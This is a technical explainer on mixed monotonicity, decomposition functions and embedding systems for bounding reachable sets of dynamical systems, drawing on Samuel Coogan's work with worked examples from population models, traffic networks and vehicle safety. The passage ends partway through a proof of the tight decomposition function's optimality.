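# Mixed monotonicity and decomposition functions in Samuel Coogan's work on reachability

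## Reachable sets and monotone systems

Mixed monotonicity is a property of dynamical systems that makes it computationally easy to find a box guaranteed to contain every state a system can reach. The system's equations are split into a part that increases with the state and a part that decreases with it. One simulation of a system with twice as many variables then gives two opposite corners of the box. Samuel Coogan, a control theorist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has worked on the method since he was at the University of California, Berkeley, where he wrote *Efficient Finite Abstraction of Mixed Monotone Systems* (2015) with Murat Arcak. He later collected the theory in a tutorial, *Mixed Monotonicity for Reachability and Safety in Dynamical Systems* (2020).

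A dynamical system is a rule for how a state changes over time. The state x is a list of n numbers, such as the positions and speeds of several cars. In continuous time the rule gives the state's rate of change, ẋ = f(x, w). In discrete time it gives the next state, x⁺ = F(x, w). The disturbance w represents influences that the engineer knows only to stay within fixed limits, such as a gust of wind or a badly measured parameter. It can be any signal within those limits, including the most damaging one, and no probabilities are assigned to it.

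The reachable set at time T is the set of all states the system can be in at that time, given any allowed starting state and any allowed disturbance. The allowed starting states usually form a box, as do the allowed disturbances. A box is the set of points whose coordinates each lie between the corresponding coordinates of a lower corner and an upper corner. In two dimensions, it is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes.

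### What a set that is too large can prove

Suppose some states are unsafe, such as those in which two cars touch. The system is safe up to time T if the reachable set contains no unsafe state at any moment from 0 to T. Simulation can show that a system is unsafe by finding one run that ends in a crash, but it cannot show that the system is safe, because any finite number of runs leaves infinitely many others unchecked. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) therefore judge most simulation-based approaches insufficient for verification.

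The exact reachable set would settle the question either way. An over-approximation, a set that contains the reachable set and may be larger, can only prove that the system is safe. Suppose a computed box puts the gap between two cars at 3 to 12 metres throughout the manoeuvre. Every gap that can occur lies in that range, so the cars cannot collide. If the box instead runs from −1 to 12 metres, the cars might be able to collide, or the negative values might be there only because the box is too big. This result leaves both possibilities open, so the engineer has to find a tighter bound or a trajectory in which the cars collide.

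Similarly, the system certainly reaches a target region if the whole over-approximation lies inside that region at the final time. Jafarpour (2025) combines the two requirements into "reach-avoid" safety in the lecture slides *Mixed Monotone Reachability in Dynamical Systems*.

Boxes are crude shapes, but they are easy to handle. A box in 20 dimensions has 1,048,576 corners, but the lower and upper corners determine all the others, so 40 numbers describe it. Checking whether two boxes overlap takes one comparison of intervals per coordinate.

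### The price of accuracy

Jafarpour cites a 1991 result by C. Moore that membership in a reachable set is undecidable, so no algorithm can correctly determine, for every system and every point, whether the system can reach that point. Reachable sets can be closely approximated, but the computation tends to become impractical as the number of state variables grows.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the standard example. The user chooses a function on the state space that is zero or negative inside a target set and positive outside it, then solves a partial differential equation that carries this function backward in time. The region where the solution is zero or negative consists of the states from which the system can be driven into the target. A similar equation gives forward reachable sets. The method handles general nonlinear dynamics, controls and disturbances, and sets of any shape.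 But the usual solvers work on a grid that covers the state space. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, six need a trillion, and ten need 10²⁰. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to avoid this growth that work only for systems that break into small subsystems. These have given exact sets for quadrotor models with six and ten state variables.

Coogan gives two applications in which computing an accurate reachable set takes too long, even when it is possible. The first is control. Many modern controllers repeatedly solve an optimization problem while the machine is running, perhaps within milliseconds each time, and the machine's future state appears in the constraints. The second is finite abstraction, in which an engineer divides the state space into cells and records which cells the system can move to from each one, producing a finite model that software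 can check exhaustively. Each cell needs its own reachability computation, so even modest examples can require thousands or millions of them. For example, dividing each of six variables into ten intervals gives a million cells, which would take almost two years at one minute per cell.

So researchers trade accuracy for speed while keeping the guarantee. They have done this with ellipsoids, zonotopes (polytopes built by adding line segments together) and interval arithmetic. Mixed monotonicity is another such method, and it starts from a class of systems for which very little accuracy is lost.

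### Systems that preserve order

For two states x and y, x ≤ y means that every coordinate of x is at most the corresponding coordinate of y. This coordinatewise order is only a partial order because some states, such as (0, 1) and (1, 0), are each larger in one coordinate and so are not comparable. The box with lower corner a and upper corner b is the set of all x with a ≤ x ≤ b.

A system is monotone if it preserves this order. When one trajectory starts below another and its disturbance never exceeds the other's, it always stays below. Angeli and Sontag's *Monotone Control Systems* (2003) describes the cooperative case, the relevant one here, as one in which the state variables reinforce each other. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) notes that monotone systems occur in biology, traffic flow and microgrids.

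Nobody has to compare trajectories to find out whether a continuous-time system is monotone. The Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, contains the answer. The system is monotone exactly when

- ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair i ≠ j, and
- ∂fᵢ/∂wₖ ≥ 0 for every i and k,

at all states and disturbances where the derivatives exist. The diagonal entries ∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ may have any sign.

The diagonal is exempt because a trajectory x that starts below a trajectory y can only pass it in some coordinate after xᵢ = yᵢ, and when the two values are equal, how fᵢ responds to xᵢ does not affect the comparison. At that moment, the other coordinates of y and its disturbance are still at least as large as those of x. By the two conditions above, raising these other quantities cannot lower fᵢ, so the rate of change of yᵢ is at least that of xᵢ, and xᵢ does not pass yᵢ. (A full proof also has to deal with the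 case where the rates are equal.)

In discrete time, the diagonal derivatives must be nonnegative as well, because a component of one state can jump past the same component of another without the two ever being equal. For example, ẋ = −x is monotone because solutions of a one-variable differential equation cannot cross, but the map x⁺ = −x is not monotone because it sends 0 and 1 to 0 and −1, which reverses their order.

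Order preservation gives a bound on the reachable set almost for free. Let the starting states fill the box from a to b, and let the disturbances stay between u and v. Write φ(t, x₀, w) for the state at time t after a start at x₀ under the disturbance w. Every allowed start satisfies a ≤ x₀ ≤ b and every allowed disturbance satisfies u ≤ w(t) ≤ v, so monotonicity gives at once

φ(t, a, u) ≤ φ(t, x₀, w) ≤ φ(t, b, v).

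Two simulations, one from each of the two corners, therefore enclose all the others, whatever the number of variables. The other 2ⁿ − 2 corners of the starting box can be ignored. The resulting box is the smallest that contains the reachable set, because both bounding trajectories are possible behaviours of the system, and any box that contains their endpoints also contains everything between them.

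Jafarpour's slides illustrate this with the system ẋ₁ = x₂³ − x₁ + w, ẋ₂ = x₁, started from the box between (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) with w between 2.2 and 2.3. The off-diagonal derivatives are 3x₂² and 1, and the derivatives with respect to w are 1 and 0. None of these is ever negative, and monotonicity doesn't restrict the diagonal derivatives, so the system is monotone. The trajectory from the lower corner with w = 2.2 and the trajectory from the upper corner with w = 2.3 bound all trajectories that start in the box.

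The same comparison is useful even when the equations are unknown. *Trajectory-Based Safety of Monotone Systems* (Galarza-Jimenez, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) builds safety certificates for unknown monotone systems from a small number of recorded trajectories, because monotonicity lets each recorded trajectory constrain unobserved ones.

### Where the two corners fail

Replacing −x₁ with −x₂ in the first equation of Jafarpour's example makes the system non-monotone, because the derivative of f₁ with respect to x₂ becomes 3x₂² − 1, which is negative throughout the starting box. With w = 2.3, trajectories from the upper corner (0.5, 0.5) and the point (0.5, −0.5) start with the same x₁, but x₁ initially grows at a rate of 1.925 from the corner and 2.675 from the other point. The second trajectory therefore immediately exceeds the supposed upper bound on x₁.

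A rotation shows the failure more starkly. The system ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ has no disturbance, and the off-diagonal entries of its Jacobian are 1 and −1, so it fails the test. Every state circles clockwise around the origin, and by t = π/2 the point (x₁, x₂) has moved to (x₂, −x₁). If the initial set is the box [0, 1] × [0, 1], the lower corner (0, 0) stays in place and the upper corner (1, 1) moves to (1, −1). These two points are no longer ordered, since (1, −1) is larger than (0, 0) in the first coordinate and smaller in the second, so no state lies between them in the required sense. Yet the true reachable set at that time is the full square [0, 1] × [−1, 0].

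Drawing the smallest box around the two endpoints, regardless of their order, does not reliably fix this. It happens to give the correct square at t = π/2, but at t = π/4 the corners are at (0, 0) and about (1.41, 0), and the smallest box around them is a line segment. The states that started at (0, 1) and (1, 0) are then at about (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), well outside the segment, so it cannot be used to prove safety.

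Some systems become monotone under a different ordering of the states. When two species compete, each slows the other's growth, so both off-diagonal derivatives are negative. Reversing the sign of one population makes both derivatives positive, and the system is monotone in the new order. The two simulations then start from the corners where one population is highest and the other lowest. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* gives the general criterion that the off-diagonal derivatives must keep their signs and no loop of interactions, ignoring direction, may have an odd number of negative links. The rotation has one positive and one negative link between the same two variables. Reversing either variable flips both signs, so one link is always negative and the rotation cannot be made monotone this way.

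Systems with mixed influences of this kind are common. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) lists competitive, inhibitory and antagonistic interactions as reasons why important real systems are not monotone. It also describes the solution, which is to embed such a system in a larger monotone one.

### The idea before 2015

Coogan's tutorial credits the embedding to Jean-Luc Gouzé and K. Hadeler. Gouzé applied it to the Lotka-Volterra equations, the classic model of interacting species, in a 1988 report, and the two published "Monotone flows and order intervals" in 1994. Both works used the embedding to bound reachable sets as well as to study stability, but most later work was about stability.

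Stability analysis and reachability analysis can use the same bounds on trajectories. An equilibrium is globally stable if every trajectory eventually settles there. If a lower and an upper bound enclose all the trajectories and both converge to the same point, every trajectory must converge to that point too. Proving stability therefore involves checking whether the bounds meet in the limit, while reachability analysis uses their values at a finite time, when they are usually still apart.

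In *The discrete dynamics of monotonically decomposable maps* (2006), Smith extended Gouzé and Hadeler's results on maps that split into increasing and decreasing parts. He gave conditions under which such a map has a globally stable fixed point, and applied them to populations divided into life stages. In *Global Stability for Mixed Monotone Systems* (2008), he showed that many then-recent stability results follow directly from the embedding, though a new result in the paper suggests the embedding might not be necessary to get them.

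The paper that Coogan calls foundational is *Non-monotone systems decomposable into monotone systems with negative feedback* (2005), by Enciso, Smith and Sontag. They studied systems that would be monotone if their feedback were held constant, but whose feedback falls as the state rises. One of their examples is the Goodwin model of gene regulation, a chain of chemicals in which each drives production of the next and the last suppresses production of the first. If the suppression signal is held at a level u, the chain settles and its last chemical produces a new signal level, k(u). Enciso and colleagues proved that if k never maps two different levels to each other, the whole system has a single equilibrium that attracts every trajectory. They also found boxes that trajectories cannot leave, which is already close to a safety result.

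Coogan and Arcak instead used the splitting to compute finite abstractions. Others had already computed them for monotone systems, and Coogan's tutorial cites 2002 work by T. Moor and J. Raisch. To abstract a mixed monotone system, Coogan and Arcak needed, for each cell of a partition, a box containing all the states reachable from that cell in one time step under any allowed disturbance. They therefore extended the existing definition of mixed monotonicity to include disturbances.

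## How a decomposition function bounds every trajectory

The two corner simulations fail on a non-monotone system because raising one variable can push another down. A decomposition function avoids this problem by giving every variable a copy. Upward influences act through the original and downward influences through the copy, so each kind of influence can be evaluated at its own worst-case value.

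For a discrete-time system x⁺ = F(x, w), a decomposition function is a continuous function d(x, w, x̂, ŵ) with n components and three properties:

- d(x, w, x, w) = F(x, w), so setting the copies equal to the originals gives back the dynamics.
- Raising any coordinate of x or w never lowers any component of d.
- Raising any coordinate of x̂ or ŵ never raises any component of d.

A system with such a function is mixed monotone with respect to d. The copies x̂ and ŵ have no physical meaning. Only the first property relates d to the system, so one system can have many decomposition functions, and some give smaller boxes than others. For a monotone system, d = F is a decomposition function that does not depend on the copies.

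In continuous time, f replaces F and the second property is weaker, because component dᵢ may depend on xᵢ in any way. The test for monotonicity likewise places no condition on the diagonal of the Jacobian. Raising x̂ᵢ must still never raise dᵢ.

### Two evaluations bound one step

Suppose the state lies in the box from a to b and the disturbance in the box from u to v. Coogan and Arcak proved that the next state then satisfies

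d(a, u, b, v) ≤ F(x, w) ≤ d(b, v, a, u).

In d(a, u, b, v), replacing a and u with the actual x and w, which are at least as large, cannot decrease d. Replacing b and v with x and w, which are at most as large, cannot decrease d either, because d never increases in its last two arguments. The result is d(x, w, x, w), which equals F(x, w), so d(a, u, b, v) is a lower bound on F(x, w). The upper bound follows in the same way.

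Their example has two states and two disturbances, all nonnegative:

F₁ = 5x₁ − x₂³ + 5w₁²
F₂ = x₁² + 3x₁x₂ − 6w₁w₂

The only downward influences are that of x₂ on F₁ and those of both disturbances on F₂. Putting hats on exactly those terms gives a decomposition function:

d₁ = 5x₁ − x̂₂³ + 5w₁²
d₂ = x₁² + 3x₁x₂ − 6ŵ₁ŵ₂

Let x lie in [0.6, 1] × [0.3, 1] and both disturbances in [0, 0.3]. For the lower bound, the plain variables take their smallest values and the hatted ones their largest:

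d₁ = 5(0.6) − 1³ + 5(0)² = 2
d₂ = 0.6² + 3(0.6)(0.3) − 6(0.3)(0.3) = 0.36

Swapping the roles gives the upper bound:

d₁ = 5(1) − 0.3³ + 5(0.3)² = 5.423
d₂ = 1² + 3(1)(1) − 6(0)(0) = 4

The next state therefore lies in [2, 5.423] × [0.36, 4]. Evaluating F itself at the two corners gives [2.973, 4.45] × [0.9, 3.46], which leaves out reachable states on all four sides.

This box is the smallest one that contains the reachable set, because each of its bounds is reached by some state. No single state reaches the lower corner (2, 0.36), since the first bound requires x₂ = 1 and the second requires x₂ = 0.3. Coogan and Arcak showed that one-step boxes are always the smallest possible when every partial derivative of F keeps its sign and the hatted variables are those with negative derivatives.

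For more steps, the box from one step becomes the starting box for the next. Coogan does this with a model of the flour beetle, whose larvae and adults eat eggs and whose adults also eat pupae. With x₁ larvae, x₂ pupae and x₃ adults, the model is

x₁⁺ = 7.88 x₃ exp(−0.005x₁ − 0.011x₃)
x₂⁺ = 0.839 x₁
x₃⁺ = x₂ exp(−0.004x₃) + 0.75x₃

More beetles mean more offspring but also more cannibalism, so d has hats on the variables inside the exponentials. If there are between 5 and 10 insects at each stage, one step gives 33.6 to 72.7 larvae, 4.2 to 8.4 pupae and 8.6 to 17.3 adults. A second step gives 38.7 to 104.9 larvae, 28.2 to 61.0 pupae and 10.3 to 21.1 adults. Computing both steps takes four evaluations of d.

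### One simulation in continuous time

In continuous time the two corners move together, according to the embedding system:

dx/dt = d(x, u, x̂, v)
dx̂/dt = d(x̂, v, x, u)

The doubled system starts at x = a and x̂ = b, and x is then the lower corner of the box and x̂ the upper corner. The system has 2n variables and no unknown input, since the disturbance appears only through its limits u and v. Earlier work had mostly kept the disturbance as an input to the doubled system. In *Computing Robustly Forward Invariant Sets for Mixed-Monotone Systems*, Abate and Coogan (2020) fixed the disturbance at its limits and studied the resulting system itself.

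The proof that the box contains every trajectory uses the southeast order on pairs of corners, in which (x, x̂) ≤ (y, ŷ) means that x ≤ y and ŷ ≤ x̂. A larger pair has a higher lower corner and a lower upper corner, so its box lies inside the box of the smaller pair. The order is called southeast because, with one variable, larger pairs lie to the lower right when x is on the horizontal axis and x̂ is on the vertical axis. A single state x₀ corresponds to the pair (x₀, x₀), a box of zero size.

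Next, let the disturbances vary again, so that the doubled system is dx/dt = d(x, w, x̂, ŵ) and dx̂/dt = d(x̂, ŵ, x, w). This system is monotone in the southeast order. To see why, write z = −x̂ and s = −ŵ, which turns the southeast order into the ordinary coordinatewise order on (x, z) and (w, s). The equations become

dx/dt = d(x, w, −z, −s)
dz/dt = −d(−z, −s, x, w)

Raising zⱼ lowers x̂ⱼ, which cannot lower any component of dx/dt. In the second equation, x occupies a hatted argument of d, so raising xⱼ cannot raise any component of d and, because of the minus sign, cannot lower any component of dz/dt. When z acts on its own rate, the two minus signs cancel. The disturbances behave the same way. All the off-diagonal derivatives are therefore nonnegative, and the system passes the Jacobian test for monotonicity. There is no exemption for x̂ᵢ because xᵢ and x̂ᵢ are different variables of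 the doubled system, so the derivative of one's rate with respect to the other lies off the diagonal.

The enclosure now takes a few lines. Let φ(t) be any trajectory of the original system, from a start x₀ in the box and under an allowed disturbance w(t). The pair (φ, φ) solves the doubled system when both disturbance copies equal w(t), because d(φ, w, φ, w) = f(φ, w). At the start, (a, b) ≤ (x₀, x₀) in the southeast order, and (u, v) ≤ (w(t), w(t)) at all times. Monotonicity preserves the order of the states, so (x(t), x̂(t)) ≤ (φ(t), φ(t)), which means

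x(t) ≤ φ(t) ≤ x̂(t).

*Verification and Runtime Assurance for Dynamical Systems with Uncertainty* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives a geometric version of the argument as a bound on each face of the box. The face where coordinate i has its lowest value moves at the rate dᵢ(x, u, x̂, v), which is no greater than fᵢ(y, w) for any state y on that face and any allowed w. When a trajectory touches the face, its coordinate i therefore changes at a rate no less than the face's, so the trajectory cannot pass through.

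The rotation ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁, on which the two corner simulations failed, has the decomposition function d = (x₂, −x̂₁). Its embedding system is

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x̂₁
dx̂₁/dt = x̂₂, dx̂₂/dt = −x₁

Starting from the square [0, 1] × [0, 1], it gives the box [−0.39, 1.80] × [−1.10, 1.10] at t = π/4. This box is larger than necessary, but it contains the states that the two ordinary simulations missed.

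Coogan's tutorial uses the same procedure to rule out collisions among three vehicles travelling in a line. Each vehicle adjusts its speed according to its distance from its neighbours, and a disturbance of up to 0.1 in either direction acts on each speed. The model has five variables (three speeds and two gaps), so the embedding system has ten. One simulation of this system proves that no collision can happen up to t = 2.25, for any starting speeds between −0.1 and 0.1 relative to the nominal speed.

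### What the bound costs

A system with 20 variables needs an embedding system with 40. Simulating from every corner of the starting box would take more than a million runs for each of infinitely many disturbance signals. Those runs would still not prove a bound in general, because an extreme trajectory of a nonlinear system can start away from the corners. The embedding system replaces this search with two fixed values, u and v.

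Evaluating the right-hand side of the embedding system requires evaluating d twice, once per corner. If d takes about as long to evaluate as f, computing the box takes about as long as two ordinary simulations. Some decomposition functions take far longer to evaluate than f, so the saving depends on having one that is quick to evaluate.

In their 2015 paper, Coogan and Arcak tested the discrete-time version on two finite abstractions. For each cell of a grid, evaluating d twice gives a box, and the cells that overlap this box are the possible next cells.

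The first test used the flour beetle model with slightly different parameters and a time step of two weeks. In laboratory experiments, the number of larvae oscillates. Coogan and Arcak wanted to prove a consequence of this in the model, namely that whenever there are at most 10 larvae and at least 40 adults, the number of larvae eventually reaches 150. They divided the state space into 2,376 boxes, and computing the abstraction took less than a second on a standard personal computer. The model checker SPIN then took 103 seconds to verify the property.

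Before running SPIN, they had to remove 14 false self-loops. When the box computed from a cell overlaps that cell, the abstraction allows the population to stay there forever, even if no real trajectory does. Such a loop can prevent a proof that something eventually happens. To detect one, they took the part of the box that overlapped the cell and computed a new box bounding the next states from there. If repeating this eventually gives a box that doesn't overlap the cell, no trajectory can stay there forever.

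The second test was a traffic network with eight road links, two sets of signals and 15-second time steps. It is not monotone, because a full road holds back the vehicles waiting to enter it, including those that would have turned into a neighbouring road. A longer queue on one road can therefore lead to a shorter queue on the next. The disturbance was the number of arriving vehicles, described by three boxes. In *Finite Abstraction of Mixed Monotone Systems with Discrete and Continuous Inputs*, Coogan and Arcak (2016) report that the grid had 3,600 boxes and that Python code on a MacBook Pro computed the abstraction in 43.8 seconds. With four signal settings, the computation required 86,400 evaluations of d, two for each combination of grid box, signal setting and disturbance box.

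The next stage was much slower. They added the current and previous signal settings to the abstraction to express requirements on their order, which gave it 57,600 states and 16.9 million transitions. Finding a signal controller that provably limited the queues took 2.04 hours.

Reachability took a small part of the total time in both tests. Coogan and Arcak did not time a competing method on either model, so the figures do not measure a speed-up. They argue for a speed-up on the grounds that the polyhedral computations used in some other abstraction methods scale exponentially with the number of states and disturbances.

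With mixed monotonicity, each box takes little computation, but the number of boxes still tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables. The traffic grid was small because four of the eight queues had only two intervals each. Ten intervals per queue would have given 100 million boxes, which would take two weeks to process at the same rate.

### Boxes that no trajectory leaves

Safety often has to hold indefinitely, but a simulation covers only a finite time. One way to prove indefinite safety is to find a robustly forward invariant set, which no trajectory starting inside it ever leaves under any allowed disturbance. If such a set contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the system is safe forever.

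Suppose the embedding system has an equilibrium (x, x̂) with x ≤ x̂, so both right-hand sides are zero there. If the embedding system starts at this point, it stays there, so the box with corners x and x̂ contains every trajectory that starts in the box, at every future time.

The box is also invariant under the weaker condition that no coordinate of the lower corner is falling and no coordinate of the upper corner is rising. Checking this requires computing 2n numbers at one point, with no simulation. Abate, Mote and colleagues use the test to verify feedback controllers by inserting the controller into the equations and checking the corners of the safe box.

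Starting from a box that passes the test, the embedding system produces nested invariant boxes. The corners move in one direction and cannot cross, so they converge to an equilibrium of the embedding system, and every trajectory that starts in the first box converges to the final box. An engineer can find an equilibrium by simulating the embedding system from such a box or by solving 2n nonlinear equations. In the journal version of their 2020 paper, Abate and Coogan also cover embedding systems that settle into a repeating cycle, in which case the union of the boxes along the cycle is invariant.

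A box can fail the test and still be invariant, because the result depends on the choice of d. But Abate and Coogan proved that with the tight decomposition function, which yields the smallest boxes, a box passes the test exactly when it is invariant.

Coogan's tutorial illustrates the method with two competing species:

ẋ₁ = x₁(1.1 + w₁ − x₁ − 0.1x₂)
ẋ₂ = x₂(4 + w₂ − 3x₁ − x₂)

Without disturbances, the populations settle at (1, 1). Let w₁ and w₂ each vary between −0.1 and 0.1. Each species holds the other back, so the hats go on the competitor:

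d₁ = x₁(1.1 + w₁ − x₁ − 0.1x̂₂)
d₂ = x₂(4 + w₂ − 3x̂₁ − x₂)

At an equilibrium with positive populations, all four brackets of the embedding system must be zero:

x₁ = 1.0 − 0.1x̂₂, x̂₂ = 4.1 − 3x₁
x̂₁ = 1.2 − 0.1x₂, x₂ = 3.9 − 3x̂₁

The first pair gives x₁ = 0.843 and x̂₂ = 1.571, and the second gives x̂₁ = 1.157 and x₂ = 0.429. The box [0.843, 1.157] × [0.429, 1.571] is therefore robustly forward invariant. The embedding system also converges to this box when it starts from the corners (0.3, 0.3) and (2, 2), so all populations that start between those corners approach the box, however the disturbances vary.

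This box is the smallest possible. The first pair of equations describes the original system with w₁ held at −0.1 and w₂ at 0.1, so the populations can settle at (0.843, 1.571). With the opposite disturbances they can settle at (1.157, 0.429), and any box containing both points must contain this one. This is a favourable case, because a system of two competing species becomes monotone when the sign of one population is reversed.

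Another of the tutorial's examples has no such shortcut:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ − x₁³ − x₂ − w
ẋ₂ = −x₂ − x₂³ + x₁ + w³

The disturbance w lies between −2 and 2. As in the rotation, the two variables affect each other in opposite directions. Here x₁ raises x₂, while x₂ lowers x₁. The embedding system gives the invariant box [−1.37, 1.37] × [−1.95, 1.95], which attracts every trajectory. Exhaustive simulation found a smaller attracting set inside it, so the box is valid but not exact.

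### What the guarantee presupposes

The enclosure is proved for the equations, so it holds for a real machine only if the equations describe the machine and the disturbance stays within its assumed limits. A simulation in Cao's *Safe Control of Partially Unknown Systems Leveraging Efficient Reachability* (2025) shows what can happen when the limits are wrong. A car had to reach a goal next to an obstacle on a road whose friction coefficient was unknown but lay between 0.1 and 0.6. Cao planned the manoeuvre using boxes from an embedding system, then ran each plan 1,000 times with random friction.

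| Friction range assumed in planning | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.6 (the full range) | 580 | 0 |
| 0.175 to 0.3 | 719 | 256 |

The narrower range contained the true coefficient only a quarter of the time. It allowed a less cautious plan, which reached the goal more often, but the boxes computed from it no longer contained every state the car could reach.

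When the limits on a disturbance such as wind are unknown, Cao estimates them from measurements. A statistical model bounds the disturbance over the box of states the system might occupy, and these bounds replace u and v in the embedding system. If the bounds hold with a certain probability, the resulting boxes contain the system's trajectory with at least that probability. More measurements can tighten the bounds and so shrink the boxes.

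The decomposition function d must also be valid along the embedding system's whole trajectory. For example, the decomposition function for the competing species requires nonnegative populations. If a corner leaves the region where d has the required properties, the bounds are guaranteed only until that moment.

Finally, the computer has to solve the embedding system accurately. Consider ẋ = x, started between 1 and 2. At t = 1 the exact box is [2.72, 5.44]. Euler's method, which holds the rate of change constant over each time step, gives [2.59, 5.19] with steps of 0.1. The system can reach 5.3, but the computed box excludes it. Smaller steps reduce the error, but a strict guarantee also requires proving a bound on the remaining error and widening the box by that amount at both ends.

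## Constructing a decomposition function

In the examples so far, each variable pushed each rate of change in only one direction, so it was easy to see where the hats belong. Many equations lack this property and need a more complicated construction.

### Derivatives of constant sign

The rule behind those examples applies whenever each partial derivative keeps the same sign over the region of interest. In each component fᵢ, the variables and disturbances with negative partial derivatives are replaced by their hatted copies. In continuous time, xᵢ stays unhatted in its own component whatever the sign of ∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ.

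Linear systems ẋ = Ax + Bw always qualify, because their derivatives are constants. Coogan splits A into A⁺ − A⁻, where A⁺ holds the diagonal and the positive off-diagonal entries, and A⁻ holds the sizes of the negative off-diagonal entries. Splitting every entry of B by sign then gives

d = A⁺x + B⁺w − A⁻x̂ − B⁻ŵ.

For example, the system ẋ₁ = −3x₁ − 2x₂ + w, ẋ₂ = 4x₁ + x₂ − w has a decomposition function with components d₁ = −3x₁ − 2x̂₂ + w and d₂ = 4x₁ + x₂ − ŵ. In discrete time, the term −3x₁ in d₁ would also have to become −3x̂₁.

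The rule fails for a small system in Coogan's tutorial:

ẋ₁ = x₂² + 2
ẋ₂ = x₁

The derivative of f₁ with respect to x₂ is 2x₂, which changes sign at zero. If a box contains both positive and negative values of x₂, neither x₂² + 2 nor x̂₂² + 2 works as d₁.

### Adding a linear correction

Suppose x₂ stays between −5 and 5, so that 2x₂ stays between −10 and 10. Adding and subtracting 10x₂ gives

x₂² + 2 = 10x₂ + (x₂² + 2 − 10x₂).

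The first term increases with x₂. The bracket never increases, because its derivative, 2x₂ − 10, is at most zero. Putting hats inside the bracket gives a valid decomposition function:

d₁ = x̂₂² + 2 + 10(x₂ − x̂₂), d₂ = x₁.

The same trick works whenever the derivatives are bounded. Suppose ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ lies between −p and q, where p and q are at least zero and may differ for each pair i, j. For each j other than i, there are two options:

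- leave xⱼ plain inside fᵢ and add p(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ), or
- put a hat on xⱼ inside fᵢ and add q(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ).

With the same options for each disturbance, component i becomes

dᵢ(x, w, x̂, ŵ) = fᵢ(ξ, π) + Σⱼ cⱼ(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ) + Σₖ eₖ(wₖ − ŵₖ).

Here ξ and π are the chosen mixtures of plain and hatted variables, and cⱼ and eₖ are the matching values of p or q. xᵢ stays plain and has no correction.

Under the first option, the derivative of dᵢ with respect to xⱼ is ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ + p, which is at least zero, and its derivative with respect to x̂ⱼ is −p, which is at most zero. Under the second option, these derivatives are q and ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ − q, which also have the right signs. When the copies equal the originals, the corrections are zero and dᵢ equals fᵢ. If a derivative of fᵢ never changes sign, p or q can be zero, and the formula reduces to the simpler rule.

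Coogan and Arcak's 2015 paper covered only derivatives of constant sign. *On sufficient conditions for mixed monotonicity* (Yang, Mickelin and Ozay, 2018) introduced the linear correction and required every derivative, including those on the diagonal, to have a finite bound on at least one side. *TIRA* (Meyer, Devonport and Arcak, 2019), which describes a Matlab toolbox of the same name, dropped the requirement for diagonal derivatives but required two finite bounds for all others. Coogan's tutorial requires only one finite bound for each off-diagonal derivative and none on the diagonal. It also allows either of the two options, whereas the earlier versions always took the smaller correction.

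Evaluating this d takes little more computation than evaluating f. Meyer and colleagues timed the method on a model of traffic spreading from one road into two, over 30 seconds of simulated time. On a laptop, it took 0.05 seconds with 3 road links and 4.4 seconds with 99. They also tried CORA, a toolbox that computes more accurate sets using zonotopes, on a smoothed version of the 3-link model. After five hours, CORA had reached only 18.3 of the 30 seconds, although they note that better settings might have helped.

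The boxes can be very loose, however. On the interval from −1 to 1, the function x² takes values from 0 to 1, but the linear correction gives bounds of −3 and 5. Yang and colleagues suggest dividing the region into pieces and bounding the function on each one. Cutting this interval at zero gives the exact range, because the derivative keeps its sign on each half. In general, each piece needs its own derivative bounds, which can be as hard to find as bounds on the function itself.

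Yang and colleagues give a second construction, which writes a function of one variable as the sum of an increasing function and a decreasing one. The increasing part is the total variation, the total amount the function has risen and fallen from the left end of the interval. For x² this gives better bounds, −1 and 3. But for −x on the same interval it gives −3 and 3, while the hat rule gives the exact bounds, −1 and 1.

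### The tight decomposition function

An anonymous reviewer of that paper asked whether any functions are not mixed monotone, and what the tightest decomposition function looks like. In 2019, Yang and Ozay, in *Tight decomposition functions for mixed monotonicity*, answered both questions for discrete time. Abate, Dutreix and Coogan (2020), in *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances*, then found the continuous-time version:

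- If x ≤ x̂ and w ≤ ŵ, then dᵢ(x, w, x̂, ŵ) is the minimum of fᵢ(y, z) over all y between x and x̂ with yᵢ = xᵢ, and all z between w and ŵ.
- If x̂ ≤ x and ŵ ≤ w, then dᵢ(x, w, x̂, ŵ) is the maximum of fᵢ(y, z) over all y between x̂ and x with yᵢ = xᵢ, and all z between ŵ and w.

The embedding system uses the minimum to move the lower corner and the maximum to move the upper corner. The formula leaves d undefined for pairs that are not ordered, but the embedding system never uses those values.

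The condition yᵢ = xᵢ is used because a trajectory can leave a box only through a face, so rates elsewhere in the box don't matter. For ẋ = −x with initial states between 1 and 2, the lower end of the interval initially falls at a rate of 1 and the upper end at a rate of 2. At t = 1 the interval is [0.37, 0.74], which is exact. Without the condition, the lower end would initially fall at a rate of 2 and the upper end at a rate of 1, and the interval at t = 1 would be [−0.81, 1.91], which is valid but far too large.

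A short proof shows that the formula gives a decomposition function. When the copies equal the originals, the only candidate is y = x and z = w, so dᵢ = fᵢ. In the first case, raising w or any coordinate of x other than xᵢ removes candidates, so the minimum cannot fall. Raising x̂ or ŵ adds candidates, so the minimum cannot rise. The argument for the maximum is symmetric. Abate and colleagues also show that d is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes at a limited rate, whenever f is. The embedding system therefore has exactly one solution from each starting box.

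To see that no other decomposition function gives smaller boxes, let g be any decomposition function, and take a box with lower corner x and upper corner x̂. Choose any state y on the face yᵢ = xᵢ and any z between w and ŵ. Replacing x and w with y and z cannot lower gᵢ, since coordinate i does not change, and replacing x̂ and ŵ with y and z cannot lower it either. Therefore

gᵢ(x, w, x̂, ŵ) ≤ gᵢ(y, z, y, z) = fᵢ(y, z).

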